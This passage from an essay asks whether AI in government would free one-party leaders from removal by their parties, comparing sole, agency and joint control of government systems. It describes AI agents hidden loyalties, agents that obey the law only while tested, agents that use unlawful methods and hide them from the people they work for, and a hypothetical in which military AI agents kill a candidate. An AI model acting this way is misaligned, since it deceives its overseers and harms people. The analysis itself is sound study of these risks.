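The plotters would have known this in advance. Some might have given up. Others might have decided that a vote was useless while Khrushchev still had access to his systems, and that they had to arrest or kill him first. Stalin's heirs reasoned this way about Beria. Automation could therefore make an orderly dismissal less likely without making a leader safe, because it would not protect him from the people around him.

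### Votes, prestige and armed men

A serious objection is that no province or ministry stopped work to defeat a leader in any of the historical cases. Armed men decided the cases of Beria and the Gang of Four. Committees protected Khrushchev in 1957, although he also needed Marshal Zhukov, and Vietnam's prime minister Nguyen Tan Dung in 2012. Prestige decided the contest between Deng and Hua Guofeng. The model of the 200 members therefore describes a kind of resistance that these parties never used, and a leader could automate every office without affecting the kinds they did use.

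Hadshar offers some evidence for this objection. She notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power, without any technological advantage, by persuading other forces not to intervene. Their success depended on whom the soldiers obeyed and whether anyone would stop them, and had little to do with how the ministries worked.

The reply is that the people who voted and gave orders won by using their offices rather than by withholding work. In 1957 Khrushchev's supporters used military and KGB aircraft and the Moscow party organization to assemble the Central Committee. Petro Shelest mattered to the plotters of 1964 because he led the Ukrainian party, and Dung had investment to distribute. If software ran the aircraft, the city and the budget, officials like these might keep their seats but would have much less to contribute to a struggle.

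Some officials have held titles that involved little work, and they were easy to remove. Podgorny in the Soviet Union and Luong Cuong in Vietnam both lost their seats in the leadership while serving as largely ceremonial heads of state. Neither case is decisive, since both men also faced a leader who wanted their job. But the cases suggest that a committee whose members had only titles would be a weak check.

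The reply does not work for every case, because prestige does not always come from office. Deng defeated Hua without holding any of the top posts, and Zhukov's influence came largely from the war rather than from his ministry. Such prestige does not depend on who writes the reports, so automation would not have reduced it. However, it belonged to people who had fought in a revolution or a world war. Senior officials in China and Vietnam today mostly owe their standing to the posts they have held, so the argument about AI applies more to these parties now than it would have in the 1950s.

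Another objection is that officials would see the danger and prevent it. Hadshar points out that almost everyone, including most powerful people today, would lose if a tiny group took control, which gives many people a reason to act early. Soviet officials protected themselves in 1966 by repealing Khrushchev's turnover rules. Committee members could likewise insist that software only advise and that a person sign every decision.

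But automation starts with clerks, who have no seats in the party bodies that choose the leader. To Lam abolished Vietnam's districts without losing a vote for much the same reason. A provincial secretary may welcome software that replaces subordinates who ignore him, and then find that it can replace him too. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because it will create many redundant and disaffected citizens. Dismissed clerks would fit that description and could cause unrest, but they could not vote the leader out.

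Members might also use AI themselves. Hadshar told Qureshi that tools which help people coordinate could give the majority more power, though the same tools would help people plan a coup. In a party that treats forming cliques as an offense and controls its members' software, the leader is more likely to benefit than the committee. A plotter who used an office system to estimate how colleagues would vote would leave a record.

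The general argument would be strongest for the armed forces, where automating offices alone changes least. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to bring much more accurate surveillance and increasingly capable autonomous military units. Hadshar worries that developers might train military systems to obey a head of state rather than the law. A leader with such forces could ignore a vote against him even if every official stopped work. A leader who had automated only his offices would still depend on military officers, as Xi does. Xi can purge generals, but their replacements could also refuse his orders.

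## Who would control the AI: ruler, party or technicians

AI systems that obeyed only the First Secretary would have helped Khrushchev in October 1964, when his colleagues removed him, but somebody would have had to install them, maintain them and guard the passwords. A ruler who replaces officials with software depends on whoever can change its instructions, read its records and appoint its operators. He might hold all these powers himself, or they might pass to security ministries, data agencies and AI companies. A party that saw the danger in time could try to keep these powers under joint control.

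### A ruler with sole control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The controller must also be able to change those goals later, and needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit the controller's own. Chin and colleagues intend the definition to cover political parties as well as machines, so it also fits a dictator who wants to govern through AI.

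To control the AI himself, a party leader would need the right to write and change the standing instructions of every government system without anyone else's approval. He would need complete logs of what each system did and who told it to, which nobody else could edit. He would need to be able to lock out any operator the same day and have a replacement ready. He would also need enough computers and electricity under his own guard to keep the systems running if some of the staff walked out.

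A ruler who governed through AI would still need reliable subordinates. One man cannot read a whole government's logs when a single city's hotline takes 60,000 calls a day. He would need trusted staff to read them, or to check summaries written by another AI system. The engineers who install his instructions could refuse, or could install something slightly different, which a leader without technical training would probably not notice. Far fewer people could refuse him than in an ordinary administration, and he could pay them better and watch them more closely, but each refusal would do more damage.

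A leader might also get sole control without openly asking for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical American president in 2032 who is losing her re-election campaign. Some of her AI advisers can pass orders directly down the military chain of command, in case she cannot reach the defense secretary in a crisis. She uses this channel to order a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Emergency channels like this are easy to justify, and few colleagues would object when a government set one up.

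Sole control of the AI works badly when the leader falls ill or dies. Brezhnev was seriously ill for years, and if the Soviet administration had taken orders from him alone, whoever controlled access to his bedside could have issued them in his name. When a leader with sole control dies, nobody can give orders unless he has already arranged access for someone else, who could then use it while he was still alive. Xi Jinping has avoided naming an heir, and a ruler who wanted to do the same would have to avoid giving anyone that access.

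### The agencies and companies that run the systems

In China several bodies share the work of running and regulating government AI and data.

| Body | What it controls | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules for AI and online platforms | A party commission on internet policy, headed by Xi |
| National Data Administration, set up in 2023 | Policy on collecting and sharing data | The main planning agency, under the premier |
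| General Office of the State Council | The national platform for government services | The premier |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police databases and population records | The premier and the party's commission on law and policing |
| Discipline commission | Data-matching on officials | Formally the Central Committee, in practice Xi |
| Information Support Force, set up in 2024 | The army's networks | The Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi |
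| City and district data bureaus | Local platforms and AI tools | Local party and government leaders |

In China, the lines of authority that do not lead directly to Xi lead to Premier Li Qiang, who once worked for him, or to local leaders whose careers the central leadership manages. In Vietnam, the Ministry of Public Security runs the national data center and the population database, and in practice it answers to its former minister, To Lam.

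These agencies can see information that Politburo members cannot. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the Cyberspace Administration has required large platforms since March 2022 to file details of any recommendation system that could sway public opinion, and to update the filing when the system changes. Operators can also use a system for purposes its designers never intended. During a rural banking scandal in Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from traveling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red.

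An agency that ran the government's AI could have the kind of power over a leader that Semichastny, the KGB chief, had over Khrushchev. Semichastny helped the plot against Khrushchev mostly by doing nothing. A data official could likewise fail to pass on an alert, delay an update or give a rival a copy of the logs. To Lam's career suggests how far such a position can lead even without AI, since his ministry held the files on his colleagues and he later took over their jobs.

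But this would not restore the party's control over its leader. The provincial secretaries who voted out Khrushchev were defending their own jobs, so they had an interest in rules that protected all officials like them. A security chief who could stop a leader would have more reason to bargain for money and protection, or to take the leader's place, than to defend a term limit that might later apply to him.

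Rulers usually protect themselves by dividing the work among rivals, and Minxin Pei found that the Chinese party already does this with surveillance. Dividing the work has a greater drawback with AI. The anti-corruption program Zero Trust was useful because it compared more than 150 databases, and a ruler who kept those databases in separate hands would be safer but less well informed.

AI companies look weaker than the ministries, at least in China. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, in November 2020, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticized them in public. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1, so an office can keep using one even if the company objects. *Algorithmic A-Legality* nevertheless treats authoritarian states as no less at risk than democracies of being absorbed by the technology they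 buy. It quotes an executive of the American software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system." The comparison is weaker for a state that can jail its supplier's executives, though that state would still need people who can run the software.

A company can build a hidden preference into an AI before delivering it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends auditing models, their training data and their training code for such secret loyalties. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, considers this kind of auditing a fundamentally difficult problem that needs much more research. A ruler who could not inspect the training would have to trust the company's engineers.

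### A design for joint control

Suppose a party adopted three rules to prevent any one person from controlling the AI systems. Nine senior office-holders besides the leader would hold electronic keys, and six of them would have to approve any change to the systems' standing instructions or to the list of operators. Every member of the Central Committee could read the logs. The systems would refuse any order that broke the party charter, the constitution or the criminal law.

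Requiring several people to approve a critical change is an established practice in computer security, and Banerjee thinks the main obstacle is putting it in place, which would reduce productivity somewhat. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the refusal rule under the name "law-following AI". They want AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which obey a law only when breaking it would leave their principal worse off. They argue that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

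*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify before deployment that an agent will obey the law even when somebody instructs it not to. The proposal extends a duty that people in government already have. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, although its extent is unclear. China has a weaker version. Its civil service law tells officials to carry out an order they think mistaken if a superior insists, but holds them responsible if they carry out one that is clearly illegal.

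O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to read the laws themselves and consult lawyers in hard cases, and do not propose translating laws into computer code. Their evidence comes from models that are now old. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while the language models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time.

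Law-following AI is still at the research stage. Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and does not claim that they reached a consensus. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the idea's legal basis and technical feasibility. A particular difficulty is that an AI agent might follow the law while inspectors are testing it and stop once they leave.

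Joint control would have two advantages for a party. First, AI systems that followed the party's rules would have switched from Khrushchev to Brezhnev as soon as the October 1964 plenum voted, while systems personally loyal to Khrushchev would not have. Second, a leader who oversteps normally gets his way unless somebody takes the risk of stopping him, so he benefits when officials free ride. If he needed six approvals, key-holders could block him by staying silent.

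### Five tests of the design

The five questions about how a rule would work on the day a leader broke it also apply to this design. It does well on clarity, since a change either has six approvals or does not. But the systems could refuse only what a written rule forbids. In China, they would have kept working for Xi in 2018, when the legislature repealed the presidential term limit by the correct procedure, and in 2022, when he broke no written rule on tenure. They could act on a term limit for the general secretary only if it were in the party charter.

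The systems would need instructions on whose judgment of a breach was final. In June 1957 the Presidium and the Central Committee both claimed the right to dismiss Khrushchev. Software running the ministries would have had to follow one of them, and whichever side had written its instructions would have had a large advantage. The party could give each committee member an electronic signature and have the systems treat a majority of signatures as a dismissal, without a meeting. Few leaders would agree to this, because it would make them easier to dismiss.

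Appointments are a greater weakness. In an illustration with invented numbers, each independent key-holder has a 50% chance of refusing an improper change, while those who owe everything to the leader always approve it.

| Key-holders loyal to the leader | Chance of blocking him if six of nine must approve | Chance of blocking him if all nine must approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 percent | 99.8 percent |
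| Three | 34 percent | 98 percent |
| Five | 6 percent | 94 percent |
| Six | Zero | 88 percent |

Requiring unanimity would make the administration fragile. If each key-holder is unavailable one day in twenty, all nine are available on only 63 percent of days (0.95^9). The government would soon want an emergency procedure, which the leader could use to bypass the key-holders. A lone key-holder who refused would also be easy to identify and remove, so the real chance of refusal would probably be well below one half.

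Open logs would make it a little easier for members to confer without the leader's knowledge, because each of some 200 committee members could see the same evidence of a breach and know that the others had it too. The system would have to send the logs to everyone automatically. If members had to request them, the record of requests would give the leader a list of suspects. Members would still have to find out which colleagues were prepared to act.

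A leader backed by the army and police could defeat this arrangement. If his troops were willing to arrest key-holders, he could get the six approvals within hours, and the software could not detect the coercion. His guards would also control access to the data centers.

### Why a leader would respect it

A leader able to change a constitution could also change this design, probably by following the correct procedure, as Xi did when he amended China's constitution in 2018. Or he could leave the jointly controlled systems running and move the important work to new ones, just as Xi bypassed the Politburo with his commissions. The rules would therefore have to cover every system the government used, and someone would have to look for any that escaped them.

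A new general secretary would have the best reason to accept joint control. He inherits colleagues he did not choose and a security chief who may already have access to everything. Requiring six signatures would protect the new leader from the security chief as much as it protected others from the leader. This fits Meng's finding that leaders accept limits when they are weak. It also implies that a party would have to adopt the design early in a leader's tenure, before the systems ran much of the administration and when hardly anyone would think the matter urgent.

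Once a leader was strong, his reasons to comply with the design would be mostly practical. Replacing a civil service takes years, so if breaking the design required that, his colleagues would have time to react, as Mexican politicians would have had if Alemán had tried to amend the constitution. But software is much easier to copy than a civil service is to replace. With a few dozen capable engineers and enough spare computers, a leader could copy the systems, remove the refusal rule and switch over. Encryption and split keys could slow this, but the engineers' willingness to do it would matter more, so the party would also depend on them.

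Law-following AI also loses much of its moral appeal in a one-party state. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it especially attractive in a democracy, because elected legislatures give the laws their legitimacy. An AI that rigorously followed Chinese law would enforce its censorship rules, with less of the leniency that individual officials sometimes show. The Central Committee might still want such an AI, because it could protect the members even if the laws were unjust.

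### Whether AI would weaken the ruler instead

Several writers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, think that autocrats have more to fear from AI than to gain. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari points out that no Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but that their subordinates could always overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An autocrat who gives AI too much power might likewise become its puppet. Harari thinks it would be hard for AI to gain such control in the United States, where even if it learned to manipulate the president, it would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual."

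This describes a real weakness of personalization, because a leader who has removed everyone able to contradict him has nobody to warn him about bad advice from any source. The best reply is that manipulation on this scale requires a system with its own lasting aims and a near-monopoly on what the leader hears. A careful ruler could consult several systems from different developers, as dictators have long kept rival intelligence services, although models trained on similar data may share the same errors. Harari concedes that AI could make Soviet-style centralized government work better, since it could process information that overwhelmed the officials in Moscow. If an AI did come to control a ruler, his party would not regain its influence, because neither he nor his colleagues would control his decisions.

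*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning worsens the information an autocratic ruler receives. Autocracies already suppress most of the elections, courts and newspapers from which democracies learn about their mistakes, and rely instead on numbers that officials can falsify. Machine learning adds to the problem because the leader's beliefs shape what the systems search for and how they classify what they find. Police software trained on past arrests, for example, directs officers to the groups they already suspected, and the new arrests then seem to confirm the suspicion. Software that deletes complaints also removes evidence the leadership could have used.

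They also give Chinese examples of officials undermining good systems. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government built an online network for reporting diseases, but local officials did not use it when Covid appeared in Wuhan, and they punished a doctor who had raised the alarm. In Xi's campaign against poverty, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that companies selling surveillance software to the government have reason to overstate its accuracy, so leaders may trust a figure more because a machine produced it.

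Farrell and colleagues wrote before language models could read and compare millions of documents, an ability that should help a ruler catch some false reports. But a badly informed ruler can still be secure, which is the more important reply. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model, without AI, in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other and better-informed subordinates cannot stop the ruler. One of its examples is Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused a catastrophic famine, but the regime survived and Mao led the party until he died. A ruler's delusion would do enormous harm to a country and might end in a lost war, but it does not by itself give a Central Committee the means to remove him.

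The errors also matter less when the state is watching the people most able to remove a leader. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concedes that AI works well when the state already knows whom it is watching, and much less well when it searches millions of people for unknown opponents. A leader's possible rivals are a few hundred officials whose names, addresses and phone numbers the security services already have.

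Another claim is that machines cannot be loyal. A bodyguard may stay with a ruler out of gratitude, or because he expects to fall if the ruler does. Software carries out commands from anyone with the right access, so a thief with the password could use it just as the ruler does. *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes treating AI systems as possible insiders, the security term for people who betray trust from within, and argues that conventional cyber security cannot solve this problem.

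Replacing many commanders with a single AI system could make a ruler more likely to lose control of most of his forces, even if the system is more reliable than any one commander. Human loyalty does set a low standard. Khrushchev had picked most of the men who removed him, and Xi has expelled generals he promoted himself. Software does not want the leader's job or resent a transfer, so a ruler might reasonably settle for reliability. But suppose ten commanders each have a 10 percent chance of betraying him, independently of one another. The chance that six or more do so is about 0.015 percent. If he replaces them with one system that has a 1 percent chance of falling into a rival's hands, he is nearly 70 times as likely to lose control of most of his forces. Real commanders influence one another, which narrows the gap, but a plotter still has to win them over one by one and risk being reported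 each time.

An AI system can also exceed its instructions without a rival tampering with it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that government AI agents not designed to follow the law may be more likely than human employees to use unlawful methods to carry out a policy. Such agents might even hide this from the person they worked for, so that he could deny knowing about it.

If a ruler told AI agents to keep a province quiet, they could use methods he had never approved, and he could learn of them from the victims. Officials also exceed their orders, but he can usually find out who did it and punish them. With software, he would need engineers who could notice the problem and shut the system down. If they could do that without his permission, they could also shut it down against his wishes.
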